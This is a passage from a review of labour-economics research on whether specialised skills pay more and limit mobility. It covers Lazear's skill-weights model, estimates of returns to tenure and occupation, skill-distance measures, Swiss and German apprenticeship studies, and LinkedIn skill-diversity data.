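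The model also assumes that workers immediately take whatever the market offers, while real job-seekers can turn offers down. Barany and Holzheu (2023), in *The Two Faces of Worker Specialization*, argued that displaced specialists may search for longer but find jobs that suit them better, last longer and have higher starting pay, and found evidence for this in French and American data. A study that covers only the first months after a layoff could therefore overstate specialists' losses.

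### Whether skills simply add up

In Lazear's formula, a unit of tax knowledge adds the same amount to output whether or not the worker knows any Java. His own example makes this doubtful, because a manager of tax software who knows no tax law may be of little use however well he programs. Suppose instead that the skills multiply, so that output is A^λ × B^(1−λ) and neglecting one skill reduces output more. At a firm that weights the skills equally, the specialist would then produce 0.40 instead of 0.50. Even at her first firm she would produce only 0.61, and after paying for her training she would be barely ahead of the balanced worker.

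*Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital* found that much of the extra pay in occupations that use specialised skills disappears after controlling for general skills. Deming (2015) found that US employment and wages had grown most in jobs that require high levels of both cognitive and social skill. He explained this with a model in which social skills make it easier for workers to divide tasks among themselves. Both results cast doubt on the simple formula, but they don't show what should replace it, because neither measures what a second skill adds to one worker's output.

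Skills may add up in a worker's pay even if they don't in production, depending on who else firms can hire. *Algorithms for Weak Optimal Transport with an Application to Economics* (2022) simulates 200 firms that combine workers with different mixes of two skills. When the economy has many specialists, a firm can get the mix it wants by hiring some of each kind, and pay is close to a simple sum of a worker's skills. When most workers are generalists, specialists are relatively expensive, and firms cannot afford enough of them to make full use of their technology. Lazear's formula would therefore fit pay better in some markets than in others.

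The formula also overstates how safe a balanced bundle is, because the balanced worker earns 0.50 everywhere only if every firm's weights sum to one. Cavounidis and Lang let the total vary, so a job that uses both skills can put more total weight on them than a job that uses one. In one version, a job that uses the skills equally gives each a weight of about 0.71, and a job that uses only A gives it a weight of 1. The balanced worker would earn about 0.71 in the first job and 0.50 in the second, so moving could lower her wage too.

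### Whether firms' weights are fixed

In Lazear's model, firms differ from one another but never change. These differences appear to be real. *Human Capital in Context* (Choi and Milone, 2026) uses a statistical model of 101 million workers and 8.4 million firms to score how well each worker suits each firm, based on how long jobs last. About a quarter of the variation in the scores comes from the particular pairing of worker and firm, rather than from some workers fitting in well anywhere or some firms suiting everyone. Workers also earned somewhat more at firms that suited them better, even though the statistical model used no wage data.

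This supports Lazear's premise that the same person is worth more at some firms than at others. It doesn't test his formula, because Choi and Milone built the formula into their score. They acknowledge that how long a job lasts is an imperfect sign of a good match, because moving costs may keep people in bad jobs.

It is more doubtful that the weights stay the same over time. Choi and Milone cite work by Hershbein and Kahn showing that the skills employers ask for change with the business cycle. The timing of layoffs adds to the problem. Lazear's model gives a worker the same chance of a good new match whenever she loses her job, but many workers lose their jobs when good matches are scarcest. In Macaluso's data, 60 per cent of the jobs destroyed in recessions required skills that were unusual for their city, compared with 47 per cent in booms.

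### Unforeseen shocks

In Lazear's model, a worker knows her chance of staying before she trains, and training doesn't change it. In practice, it may depend on her skills. Molina-Domene (2018), in *Labor specialization as a source of market frictions*, found that firms with more specialised workforces kept their workers during slowdowns and even raised their wages. If specialising makes a worker more likely to keep her job, the comparison at a fixed *p* overstates its risk.

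The larger problem is that workers can misjudge *p*, the probability of staying. A worker who knows the odds has not necessarily chosen badly if she loses heavily after a layoff, because she accepted that risk in return for higher pay if she stayed. Suppose instead that she believes *p* is 0.9 and learns the bundle (0.77, 0.23), expecting a net gain of 0.32. If *p* is actually 0.3, her expected net gain is 0.23, compared with 0.25 from the balanced bundle and 0.26 from the best bundle for the true odds. She cannot undo the choice, because she has already paid for the training.

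A shock that hits many firms does more damage because it also changes the jobs she might move to. Suppose a new technology makes skill A less useful, and every firm that weighted it at 0.8 now weights it at 0.2. The specialist (0.8, 0.2) earns 0.32 at each of them. More offers from these firms would not raise her wage, so a thick market no longer protects her. Moretti and Yi studied closures of individual firms while others in the industry carried on, so their results do not show that a large market would help if the whole industry stopped needing the same skill.

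Cavounidis and Lang simulated this kind of shock over a 40-year career. Workers in the simulation can move to any job at no cost, so only a change in the value of their skills can harm them. They begin with equal amounts of manual, routine and abstract skill. Routine skill is the most valuable at first, so they invest most in it. Then, without warning, its value falls by a third while that of abstract skill rises by more than half.

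Someone who starts work just as the shock arrives earns 4.5 per cent more over her career than someone who finished before it. Someone with ten years' experience moves towards abstract work but never gets back to the earnings, net of training costs, that she would have had without the shock. A worker with 30 years' experience hardly adjusts and stays in mostly routine jobs. Older workers have less time to recoup the cost of new training, and they already have so much routine skill that learning something else barely changes which job is best for them.

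This can happen early in a career. In a simpler simulation with two skills, workers with less than about four years' experience switched quickly to the skill that had become more valuable, while those with more experience stayed with the old one. Cavounidis and Lang chose its numbers so that workers would tend to specialise, and they present both simulations as examples, not forecasts. They also leave out the cost of moving and limits on borrowing, either of which could make adjustment harder for real workers.

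## Whether skills are tied to the firm, the industry, the occupation or the task

Lazear's puzzle was that a year with the same employer seemed to raise pay nearly as much as a year of work experience. Economists disagree about how much staying with an employer raises pay and what kind of skill produces the gain. The kind of skill determines how much of the gain a worker can take to a new employer.

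### Pay and years with one employer

Good matches between workers and jobs last longer than bad ones, and this alone can make pay appear to rise with tenure, the time a worker has spent with her current employer. Suppose 100 people start new jobs, and none of them ever learns anything or gets a rise. Half are in jobs that suit them and earn 110, while the other half earn 90. Each year 10 per cent of the well-matched workers and 50 per cent of the badly matched ones leave. After two years about 40 well-matched and 12 badly matched workers remain, and their average pay is 105. Anyone comparing them with new starters, who average 100, would wrongly conclude that two years of tenure raise pay by 5 per cent.

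Joseph Altonji and Robert Shakotko dealt with this problem in 1987 by comparing different years of the same job. Their method uses only the difference between a worker's tenure in a given year and her average tenure over the years they observed her in that job. A good match makes a job last longer, but the match is equally good in every year of the job, so it cannot distort a comparison between those years. Their preferred estimate was that ten years of tenure raise pay by about 7 per cent, on top of what ten years of work would add anywhere.

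Topel (1991), in *Specific Capital, Mobility, and Wages*, found a much higher figure using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. He began with the pay growth of people who stayed in their jobs, which combines the gains from tenure and general experience. He then subtracted the gain from experience, which he estimated by comparing the starting pay of people who had worked for different lengths of time before joining. For example, if stayers' pay grows by 6 per cent a year and each earlier year of work raises starting pay by 4 per cent, tenure is worth 2 per cent a year. Experienced people have had more time to find a job that suits them, so this method probably overstates the gain from experience and, if anything, understates the gain from tenure. Topel still found that ten years of tenure raise pay by about 25 per cent, which he interpreted as what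 a typical worker would lose if the job ended for reasons outside their control.

Altonji and Williams (2005), in *Do Wages Rise with Job Seniority?*, explained why the two estimates differed so much. Topel had paired wages with tenure from a different year and used a separate survey to remove the general trend in wages, and the two statistical methods also differed. After dealing with these problems, Altonji and Williams found that ten years of tenure raised wages by about 12 per cent in the data the earlier studies had used. They thought even this was probably too high because of how all the studies measured wages. Newer data for 1983 to 1991 also gave a modest estimate. The plausible range is therefore roughly 7 to 12 per cent, well below Topel's figure.

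A worker who loses a job can lose a good match as well as the gain from tenure. In an earlier paper, *The Effects of Labor Market Experience, Job Seniority, and Job Mobility*, Altonji and Williams found that people laid off after more than a year in a job lost a substantial amount because they also lost a good match, while inexperienced workers who quit tended to move to considerably better matches. So a fall in pay after a layoff doesn't measure firm-specific skill alone. A worker who has lost an unusually good job may earn less in the next one even if she can use everything she knows there.

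### Years in an industry

Someone who has spent ten years at one brewery has also spent ten years in brewing. If employers pay for knowledge of brewing, a study that counts only years with the employer will make it look like they pay for knowledge of one firm. Parent (2000), in *Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile*, tested this by also counting each worker's total experience in the industry. He used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics for 1981 to 1987 and the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows a younger group of Americans, for 1979 to 1991. The wage return to years with the employer almost vanished under all three statistical methods he used. The result varied somewhat between types of occupation, and in some the return was negative.

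Derek Neal reached a similar view in 1995 by studying displaced workers in the United States. When a plant closes, everyone loses whatever was specific to the firm, but only those who change industry also lose what was specific to the industry. Neal found that changing industry lowered wages more for people who had worked longer before losing their jobs, as expected if they had built up industry skills. People who change industry may differ from those who do not, so he used the size and growth of industries to help predict who would switch.

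Industry skill also appears to affect which industry workers move to when they change jobs. *Sector-Specific Training and Mobility in Germany* found that German men who received training in a sector after their apprenticeships were more likely to find their next job in that sector. Most earlier studies had concluded that this training was general, because they distinguished only between general and firm-specific skill.

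It is less clear that skills are tied to the industry itself. Industry codes classify workers by what their employer sells, so a brewer and an accountant at a brewery have the same code. The accountant could probably use most of her skill at a hospital, but the brewer could not. If people who change industry often change occupation too, skill that appears specific to the industry may be specific to the occupation. In Swiss data described below, young workers rarely changed industry without also changing occupation.

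### Years in an occupation

In *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital* (2009), Gueorgui Kambourov and Iourii Manovskii applied the same approach to occupations. They compared workers' time in an occupation with their time in the industry and with the employer, and concluded that much of the skill workers gain from experience is specific to their occupation. This would explain why an accountant can move to a hospital more easily than a brewer can.

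Occupation codes are also an imperfect measure of changes in skill use. In many classifications managers form a separate occupation, so a promotion to manager counts as a change of occupation even if the person still uses all her earlier skills. The codes also count a move from electrician to car mechanic the same as a move from electrician to office clerk, although the electrician can use some of his technical skill as a mechanic and very little as a clerk.

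### Tasks and skill distance

Robert Gibbons and Michael Waldman proposed in 2004 that much of what people learn at work is specific to the tasks they perform. On this view, a worker who changes employer, industry or job title loses little if the new job involves similar tasks, and a lot if it does not. The idea resembles Lazear's, since both treat a job as a mixture of skills or tasks that many employers want in different proportions.

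Poletaev and Robinson (2008), in *Human capital specificity*, used US surveys of displaced workers from 1984 to 2000 to test whether skills are tied to the industry, the occupation or the type of work. They scored every job on four basic skills using the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government catalogue of job requirements. Pay losses after displacement followed changes in this mix of skills more closely than changes in industry or occupation code. Workers whose mix changed had mostly moved to jobs that required much less skill, so part of their loss came from moving to less skilled work and part from moving to a different kind of work.

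Christina Gathmann and Uta Schönberg (2010) also found that displaced workers in Germany lost more pay when their new occupation was further from the old one. They attributed part of the wage growth of medium-skilled workers to task-specific skill. Eckardt (2024), in *Training Specificity and Occupational Mobility*, uses their formula for skill distance, which starts from the share of people in each occupation who perform each task. The table gives invented shares for three occupations.

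| Occupation | Calculating | Advising customers | Repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Bank clerk | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Mechanic | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Call the shares in one occupation *a* and those in the other *b*. The similarity of the two occupations is

Σ(*a* × *b*) / √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²)

where Σ means adding up over all the tasks. Skill distance is 1 minus this number. It is 0 if two occupations involve the same tasks in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no task in common.

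For the bookkeeper and the bank clerk, the top of the fraction is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76. The squares add up to 0.80 for the bookkeeper and 0.85 for the clerk, so the bottom is √(0.80 × 0.85), or about 0.82. Their similarity is 0.92, so their skill distance is 0.08. For the bookkeeper and the mechanic, the top is 0.40 and the bottom is √(0.80 × 1.06), or about 0.92. Their similarity is 0.43, so their skill distance is 0.57, about seven times the distance between the bookkeeper and the clerk.

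The formula compares proportions and ignores levels. Suppose that in an assistant's job 40 per cent of people calculate, 20 per cent advise customers and nobody repairs anything. The distance from bookkeeper to assistant is then 0, although the assistant's job involves half as much of each task. The formula would therefore not detect the downward moves that Poletaev and Robinson found among displaced workers. It also gives the same distance in both directions, so it cannot show that moving from bookkeeper to assistant might be easier than the reverse.

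Eckardt calculated distances between 13 broad groups of German occupations from surveys in which about 20,000 people at a time reported the tasks they did at work. The distances ranged from 0.02 to 0.59 and averaged 0.35. The average fell to 0.28 when weighted by the occupations apprentices worked in, because people tend to end up in occupations fairly close to the one they trained for. Studies of people who changed occupation therefore mostly cover the easier moves.

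### Swiss apprentices one year after graduation

Apprenticeships make it easier to separate skills tied to the firm from skills tied to the occupation, because each apprentice trains in one firm for one named occupation and can then leave either. Mueller and Schweri (2015), in *How specific is apprenticeship training?*, studied 878 Swiss apprenticeship graduates who had a job a year after finishing. About 51 per cent were still at the firm that had trained them, 42 per cent had changed firm but not occupation, and 7 per cent had changed both.

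Mueller and Schweri studied the wages of graduates after their training. Those who stayed in the same firm and occupation earned 23.31 Swiss francs an hour on average, those who changed only firm earned 22.86, and those who changed both earned 21.74. Among graduates with similar backgrounds, test scores, grades and attitudes towards their training, those who changed only firm earned the same as those who stayed, while those who changed occupation earned 4.5 per cent less.

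This comparison probably understates the wage loss from changing occupation. Many people change because they get a good offer, and they tend to choose occupations that use some of what they learned. Graduates forced into a random occupation would do worse. To allow for this, Mueller and Schweri used local conditions that push people to move but should not affect their pay directly, such as how many apprentices in the region and industry leave their training firms. The estimated loss from changing occupation rose to 9.4 per cent, while the estimated effect of changing only firm remained zero. A second method gave a loss of 13 per cent, but with a wide margin of error. Only 63 people in the sample had changed occupation, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

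The result also depends on how narrowly one defines an occupation. Mueller and Schweri's main estimate uses 39 broad categories, under which 7 per cent of graduates had changed occupation. Under the finest classification, 12 per cent had, and their estimated loss was 6.3 per cent. Many of the additional changes were between occupations that require similar skills, so the smaller loss is consistent with the task view.

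The graduates' own opinions show the same pattern. They rated how useful their training was for their current job from 1 ("not useful") to 4 ("very useful"). The average was 3.31 for those who had stayed, 3.23 for those who had changed firm and 2.12 for those who had changed occupation. Mueller and Schweri treat the 2.4 per cent drop between the first two groups as the firm-specific part of training, and the further 34.4 per cent drop as the occupation-specific part. These percentages understate the losses because the scale starts at 1. If "not useful" counted as zero, the drops would be about 3.5 and 50 per cent.

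A simple model in Mueller and Schweri (2012), *The returns to occupation-specific human capital*, relates such shares to pay. If training raises pay by *r*, a worker who changes firm keeps (1 − φ)*r*, where φ is the firm-specific share of the training. A worker who also changes occupation keeps (1 − φ)(1 − ω)*r*, where ω is the occupation-specific share for that move. If training raises pay by 25 per cent, φ is 2.4 per cent and ω is 34.4 per cent, a worker who changes only firm loses 0.6 percentage points of the gain, and a worker who changes both loses 9 in total.

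Apprentices may learn skills specific to the firm even if leaving it doesn't affect their pay. Mueller and Schweri point out that the firm may keep the whole return to such skills, in which case graduates lose no pay by leaving. Firms might also reward loyalty only after many years, which a survey one year after graduation cannot detect.

German studies disagree more about the effects of changing firm and changing occupation. Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender found that graduates who left medium-sized and large training firms lost pay at first but caught up after some years. Bernd Fitzenberger and colleagues found that changing firm lowered pay on average, as did changing occupation and job together, while an earlier study by Fitzenberger and Alexandra Spitz found that changing occupation raised pay. Mueller and Schweri suspect that strong employment protection and industry-wide wage agreements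 make the effects of moving harder to observe in Germany.

### Germans working outside their training

Eckardt used a 2 per cent sample of German social security records from 1975 to 2010, covering 291,098 people who had completed an apprenticeship. The 40 per cent average that Microeconomic Insights reports for people working outside their training comes from this research. The share of apprentices working in the occupation group they trained for falls from about 75 per cent at the start of their careers to 55 per cent after 25 years of experience.

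Workers with and without training for their current occupation earn nearly the same, after allowing for experience and for lasting differences between people. This comparison may understate the wage loss from working outside one's training, because people who do so may have an unusual talent for their new occupation that makes up for what they were never taught. An office worker with a gift for selling, for example, is more likely to become a salesperson than one without it.

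Eckardt used the number of apprenticeship vacancies in each occupation, region and year to separate the effect of training from that of talent. If firms post few vacancies for craft workers, some people who would have preferred craft work will go into construction, for reasons unrelated to their talent for building. She used such changes in demand to predict each person's chance of choosing each training and each occupation, then corrected the wage comparison for those choices. She estimates that workers who lack training for their occupation earn 14 per cent less than they would with it, roughly the value of two years of experience. The penalty falls to about 7 per cent after ten years in the occupation, then stays there.

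The whole penalty comes from the correction, so its reliability depends on the correction's assumptions. One assumption is that, once Eckardt has accounted for construction vacancies, craft vacancies do not affect construction wages in any other way. The estimate barely changed when she compared only people in the same occupation and year, or in the same industry and year, which is reassuring. But the average penalty also depends on an assumption about the statistical distribution of unobserved talent, which she acknowledges she could not fully test. The penalty was smaller with more finely defined occupations, as it was in Switzerland.

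The 14 per cent is the gap between a worker's pay and what she would earn in her current occupation if she had trained for it, not the fall in her pay when she leaves her old one. Someone who moves from a badly paid occupation to a well-paid one may earn more than before but still less than her trained colleagues. In Eckardt's estimates for separate pairs of occupations, craft workers appear to earn considerably more in sales and finance than in craft work, while health workers appear to earn less than half their usual pay in office jobs. The figure for health workers is hard to believe, and estimates for individual pairs are probably much less reliable than the overall average. Averaged over all the pairs, people earn about 5 per cent less than they would in the occupation they trained for.

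Skill distance on its own accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation between pairs of occupations. Pay was about 7 percentage points lower when the distance was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) greater. After allowing for some occupations paying more than others, the figure fell to 4 points, which is too imprecise to rule out no effect. These results agree with the evidence from displaced workers that pay is lower when the distance is greater, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much lower.

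### Why people leave the occupation they trained for

Eckardt thinks that most apprentices who leave their training occupation do so because they learn something they did not know when they chose it, usually as teenagers. They may discover that they have other talents or that other occupations pay better. Among those who were youngest when they chose, 42 per cent ended up in another occupation, compared with 37 per cent of those who were older. Eckardt doubts that those who left were merely waiting for a suitable vacancy, because fewer than 8 per cent of them returned within a year. Demand also changed, and between 1980 and 2000 the share of people working in their training occupation fell most where the work was routine.

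The fact that few people return to their old occupation is weaker evidence that they left by choice than it seems. Someone who could not find work in her own occupation gains experience in the new one, and after a few years has less reason to go back, even if she never wanted to leave. Eckardt's later paper, *When Skills Are Specific* (2026), suggests that this happens to some apprentices. It found that German apprentices who graduated when unemployment was high had lasting earnings losses and were less likely to work in the occupation they had trained for. The poorer match between training and work accounted for 20 per cent of the effect on wages. Apprentices may have to leave their occupation because training firms keep fewer of them in a slump, or because demand falls in that occupation in particular.

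Workers can also retrain to gain the missing skill. Eckardt (2024) assumes that this would take two years, because about a third of an apprenticeship is general education that a worker would not need to repeat. In 2010, retraining would have cost about €32,400, including lost earnings, and raised pay by about €2,600 a year, so recovering the cost would have taken more than twelve years, even without counting interest. Eckardt calculates that retraining would be financially worthwhile for people who leave their occupation within about seven years of starting work, who make up 88 per cent of those who change occupation only once. Yet at most 13 per cent of apprentices train for a second occupation, and some of the others may be unable to afford it.

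### The cost of each kind of move

The strongest evidence is that changing employer within the same occupation lowers wages less than changing occupation. In the Swiss study, which measured both kinds of move in the same people, changing employer did not lower wages. The loss is probably larger for people with long tenure, up to about 12 per cent after ten years, but Parent's results suggest that they could avoid most of it by staying in the same industry.

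A change of occupation code usually lowers pay, though nobody has measured the amount precisely. The Swiss estimate of the loss doubled after correction for who chose to move, and the German one rose from almost nothing to 14 per cent, so the figures depend heavily on each study's method.

Displaced workers probably lose more pay the more the tasks in their new job differ from those in their old one, since studies in the United States and Germany both found this. The size of the loss for a given skill distance is much less certain, because the distance formula ignores the level of skill and the German estimates are imprecise. A bookkeeper should lose less pay by moving to bank work than to garage work, but these studies can't be used to predict how much less.

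## Whether specific training pays more and limits moves

Skill distance describes a single move, such as the one from bookkeeping to bank work. A teenager choosing an apprenticeship doesn't know which move she may have to make, so the distance from her training to all the jobs she could end up in matters to her. Eggenberger and colleagues scored each Swiss apprenticeship on this distance. In the 2018 version of their study, they used the scores to test predictions about pay and mobility that they derived from Lazear's model.

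### How the score works

Swiss training curricula suit this purpose because they are legally binding. Apprentices spend three or four days a week at a firm and one or two at a vocational school. Both must teach the same curriculum, and independent examiners check what apprentices have learned.

Each curriculum is a list of learning goals. Eggenberger and colleagues sorted these goals by hand into more than 150 skills, such as customer service, stockkeeping, measurement technology and physics. In later work, Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner used machine learning to sort 22,009 goals into 248 skills. A skill's weight is its share of the goals in a curriculum, so if 12 of 100 goals are about selling, selling has a weight of 12 per cent.

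These weights are enough to calculate the skill distance between any two occupations. The specificity of an occupation is its average distance from all the jobs in the labour market, so a distance counts for more if the other occupation has more jobs:

specificity of *a* = Σ distance(*a*, *b*) × (jobs in *b* ÷ all jobs)

Suppose that the only occupations are bookkeeper, bank clerk and mechanic. The distance is 0.08 between bookkeeper and bank clerk, 0.57 between bookkeeper and mechanic, and 0.52 between bank clerk and mechanic. The table gives each occupation's specificity in two invented labour markets.

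| Occupation | 30% bookkeepers, 50% bank clerks, 20% mechanics | 10% bookkeepers, 10% bank clerks, 80% mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Bank clerk | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Mechanic | 0.43 | 0.11 |

The mechanic has the same skills in both markets, but they are specific in the first and general in the second.

Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Commercial employees, the most general occupation, scored −1.9, and dairy technologists, among the most specific, scored 1.5. Dental technicians also had highly specific skills.

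An occupation is specific mostly because it lacks the skills that many other jobs require, so one that involves rare knowledge can still be general. In the German magazine *Wirtschaft und Beruf*, Eggenberger, Rinawi and Backes-Gellner (2015) gave the example of opticians, who know about eye diseases but have a fairly general bundle of skills because they also learn selling, stockkeeping, organisation, manufacturing techniques and physics.

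Critics of apprenticeships have long wanted fewer and larger occupations, so that graduates have more jobs to choose from. Eggenberger and colleagues replied that a small occupation does not limit mobility if its skills overlap enough with those of other occupations. Small occupations may also make firms more willing to train, because the curriculum fits their work more closely.

The score is an imperfect measure of what workers can do. The number of learning goals about a skill may not reflect how long apprentices spend on it or how well they learn it. Some training firms don't use every skill in the curriculum, or teach skills that it leaves out (*The costs of standardized apprenticeship curricula for training firms*). Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner assigned a 60-year-old worker the skills in the current curriculum, assuming she had kept up with her trade. They compared apprenticeship occupations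 only with one another, which leaves out jobs that require a university degree.

### What the score predicts

Workers with specific training change occupation less often. Eggenberger, Rinawi and Backes-Gellner (2015) found this in Swiss survey data in *Measuring the Specificity of Occupational Training Curricula and Labor Market Flexibility*. They also found that people who did change occupation lost more pay when the new skill bundle was very different from the old one. Geel and colleagues found that German workers with more specific training were less likely to change occupation at any time in their careers. The 2018 study found higher returns to more specific training, so there is a trade-off between returns and mobility.

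The wage premium for specific training does not seem large. Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner studied 39,517 Swiss workers and found only a weak positive correlation between specificity and earnings before any job loss. They measured annual earnings and included part-time workers, who made up about a third of the Swiss workforce. If people in specific trades work longer hours, those hours explain part of the correlation.

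Not everyone with specific training gets the premium. Grønning, Kriesi and Sacchi (2020) found that occupation-specific skills secured a high income early in the career only for men who had trained in typically male or gender-neutral occupations. If specific skills raised pay by themselves, women would benefit too. This suggests that the premium depends on which specific trades a person can enter, or on how employers value the work in them.

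Geel and Backes-Gellner (2009), in *Occupational Mobility Within and Between Skill Clusters*, used a German survey from 2005 and 2006 to group occupations that require similar combinations of skills. Workers gained pay when they moved to another occupation in the same group and lost pay when they moved to a different group. Those who left more specific occupations gained less or lost more. Among workers who moved, those from very specific occupations were comparatively likely to stay within their group.

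Geel and Backes-Gellner give the example of a clockmaker, whose industry is small and shrinking. Clockmaking may still be a good choice because it requires much the same skills as medical technology and toolmaking, which belong to a large and growing group.

An average distance can hide this kind of advantage. Suppose one occupation is at a distance of 0.5 from every other job, while another is at 0.1 from a fifth of jobs and 0.6 from the rest. Both have a specificity of 0.5, but workers in the second occupation could use most of their skills in a fifth of jobs. Since workers choose among offers rather than taking jobs at random, the distance to the nearest large group of jobs may predict their prospects better than the average does.

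However, the reason for moving may explain some of the gap between gains and losses, if people with good offers tend to move to similar occupations and people who are forced to move tend to go to very different ones.

### Skill or ability

Specific trades may pay more because they attract people who would earn more anywhere. Suppose able workers earn 5,500 francs a month and others earn 4,500, whatever they train for. If 70 per cent of the people in a specific trade are able and 30 per cent of those in a general trade are, average pay is 5,200 francs in the specific trade and 4,800 in the general one. The specific trade appears to pay a premium of 8 per cent, although its training adds nothing. If abler teenagers preferred general trades, the same comparison would understate the premium.

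Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner acknowledge that people probably choose occupations partly according to how much they can earn in them, which makes it hard to estimate the effect of skills on the level of pay. They leave open whether the positive correlation in their data comes from skill or from this selection.

Following the same people over time works well for studying job loss but does not help in studying the effects of specific training. Most people train only once, so there is no earlier period with different training to compare with.

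*Learning the Right Skill* (Cnossen, Piracha and Tchuente, 2023) measured skills from the text of all Dutch vocational curricula and found that the returns to them depended strongly on how people sorted themselves into programmes. This casts doubt on any wage comparison between trades that ignores who chose them. Social skills and resource management, both useful in many jobs, had the highest returns. The study covered only basic and cross-functional skills, so it cannot show whether a specific bundle of skills pays more than a general one.

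Besides differences in ability, risk could also help explain the wage premium for specific training. If people dislike risk, fewer will choose a trade that offers little to fall back on, and employers will have to pay more to attract workers. The premium would then be a real reward for specific training, but part of it would compensate workers for risk rather than reflect higher productivity. A worker who loses her job after two years would have received very little of that compensation.

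Several research designs could separate these explanations:

- **School grades and test scores.** Comparing people with the same results at 15 removes some differences in ability, but not differences in ambition or manual talent.
- **Training places.** In some years a region has many places for dairy technologists and in others very few, so similar teenagers end up with different training. Eckardt used German vacancies in this way to study people working outside their training. The method could measure the specificity premium too, as long as vacancies do not also reflect changes in what the trade pays.
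- **Oversubscribed places.** Where a firm or school ranks its applicants, researchers could compare those who narrowly got a place in a specific trade with those who narrowly missed one.
- **Curriculum reforms.** Apprentices who start a trade just before and just after its curriculum becomes more general should be much alike. A lasting difference in their pay would probably come from the training, unless the reform was itself a response to changing demand.

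None of these designs alone would show whether the extra pay compensates for risk or rewards scarce skill. Either would appear as a premium for the training, regardless of who took it. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know whether the premium is larger in trades where forced moves are more common, after adjusting for productivity.

### Unable to leave or happy to stay

Low mobility is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose workers with general skills earn 100 whether they stay or move. A worker with specific skills who earns 115 and could earn 100 elsewhere has lost nothing by specialising. One who earns 100 and could earn only 85 elsewhere has worse options outside the occupation than a general worker. Both would lose 15 by leaving, so both would rarely change occupation. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare what specific workers could earn elsewhere with what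 general workers earn, as well as measure the loss from leaving.

Preference may also keep people in an occupation. Someone who chooses to become an interior decorator at 15 may like the work more than a commercial employee likes hers, and would stay even if other jobs paid a little more.

Layoffs help to separate these cases because a good wage can no longer keep workers at their old firm. In *Labor market transitions after layoffs*, Rinawi, Krapf and Backes-Gellner (2014) measured specificity from a list of 26 skills compiled by Swiss career counsellors. After a layoff, workers with more specific skills were less likely to find a job in a different occupation and more likely to be unemployed for a long time. The results changed little when the comparison allowed for former wages and unemployment benefits, so high expectations from a well-paid job are unlikely to be the whole explanation.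 This is the best evidence that workers with specific skills are partly stuck in their occupations.

But those who found work earned a premium, which fits Barany and Holzheu's argument that displaced specialists may search for longer because they are waiting for a better match. A long search can therefore mean that a worker has few options or that she is waiting for a good one. Researchers could tell which from records of job applications and offers, which would show whether employers turned her down or she never applied outside her trade.

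Counts of occupation changes also combine promotions with setbacks. Caines, Hoffmann and Kambourov found that workers with apprenticeship degrees are quite mobile, but that their moves, unlike those of workers without a formal degree, are clearly either upgrades or downgrades in skill. Low mobility is therefore good for workers if specific training mainly prevents downgrades, but bad if it mainly prevents upgrades. For this reason, Groenning (2021), in *Institutional Characteristics of Upper Secondary Vocational Education and Training in Switzerland*, treats upward and downward changes in occupational status as separate outcomes. She examines how specific the training is, how standardised it is and how its level compares with that of other programmes, since each might affect these outcomes.

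### Specialised and diverse workers on LinkedIn

A curriculum describes what people learned at the start of their careers. *Navigating the skill diversity frontier* (Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany, 2026) instead uses the skills people later list on LinkedIn. It covers about 2.4 million US workers who had listed at least five skills before 2022, and measures their skills between 2020 and 2022 and their careers between 2023 and 2025.

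They arranged 16,753 skills in a network that runs from broad skills to narrow ones. For example, the network has an arrow from Python to deep learning if most people who list deep learning also list Python, but few people who list Python also list deep learning. A skill counts as general if its arrows lead, directly or through other skills, to a large part of the network, and as specialised if they lead to little or nothing. A worker's specialisation is the average specialisation of all her skills.

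The network divides into 12 domains, such as finance, health care and software. Diversity measures how evenly a worker's skills spread across them:

diversity = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where *p* is the share of her skills in each domain. Someone with five skills in each of two domains has a diversity of 2. Someone with nine skills in one domain and one in another has a diversity of 1.4, and someone with all ten in one domain has a diversity of 1.

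The third measure, the frontier score, compares people who are about equally specialised. Carpanelli and colleagues divided the sample into 100 groups by specialisation and found the most diverse person in each. If that person's diversity is 6, a worker in the same group with a diversity of 3 has a frontier score of 0.5. The score depends on one extreme person in each group of about 24,000, so a single profile padded with unrelated skills could lower the scores of everyone else in the group.

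Specialisation in this sense measures how narrow a worker's skills are, not how few jobs use her combination of skills, so the LinkedIn results are only indirect evidence on the trade-off between pay and mobility.

The table gives the estimates, each from a separate regression on 1.6 million workers. The regressions control for age, gender, education, number of listed skills, profile activity, industry, company size and type of work. For specialisation and diversity, each estimate is the change associated with an increase of one standard deviation.

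| Outcome | Specialisation | Diversity | Frontier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wage of the worker's occupation (log) | 0.160 | −0.241 | −1.629 |
| Promotion | 0.0002 (not significant) | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Move to another role at a similar level | 0.0007 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Such a move into a less AI-exposed occupation | 0.0001 (not significant) | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Adding an AI skill | 0.0010 | −0.0003 | −0.003 |
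| Number of skills added | 0.164 | 0.217 | 1.355 |

Specialised workers tend to be in better-paid occupations, and workers with more diverse skills in worse-paid ones. LinkedIn does not record what each person earns, so the wage used is the national median for the occupation. The result therefore does not show whether a specialist earns more than a colleague in the same occupation, and it is not an estimate of the specificity premium.

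The wage estimates are also implausibly large. Taken literally, the estimate of −1.629 means that someone with the highest possible frontier score works in an occupation that pays about 80 per cent less than the occupation of someone with a score of zero. The paper's chart for women shows average log wages between about 5.5 and 7.25, but the natural log of $60,000 is 11. Counting missing wages as zero would produce averages like these, and the wage results would then partly reflect which workers had a recorded wage.

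Carpanelli and colleagues found no significant relation between specialisation and promotion, although they had expected specialised workers to win more promotions. When they simply sorted workers into specialists and others, the specialists were 0.4 percentage points less likely to be promoted.

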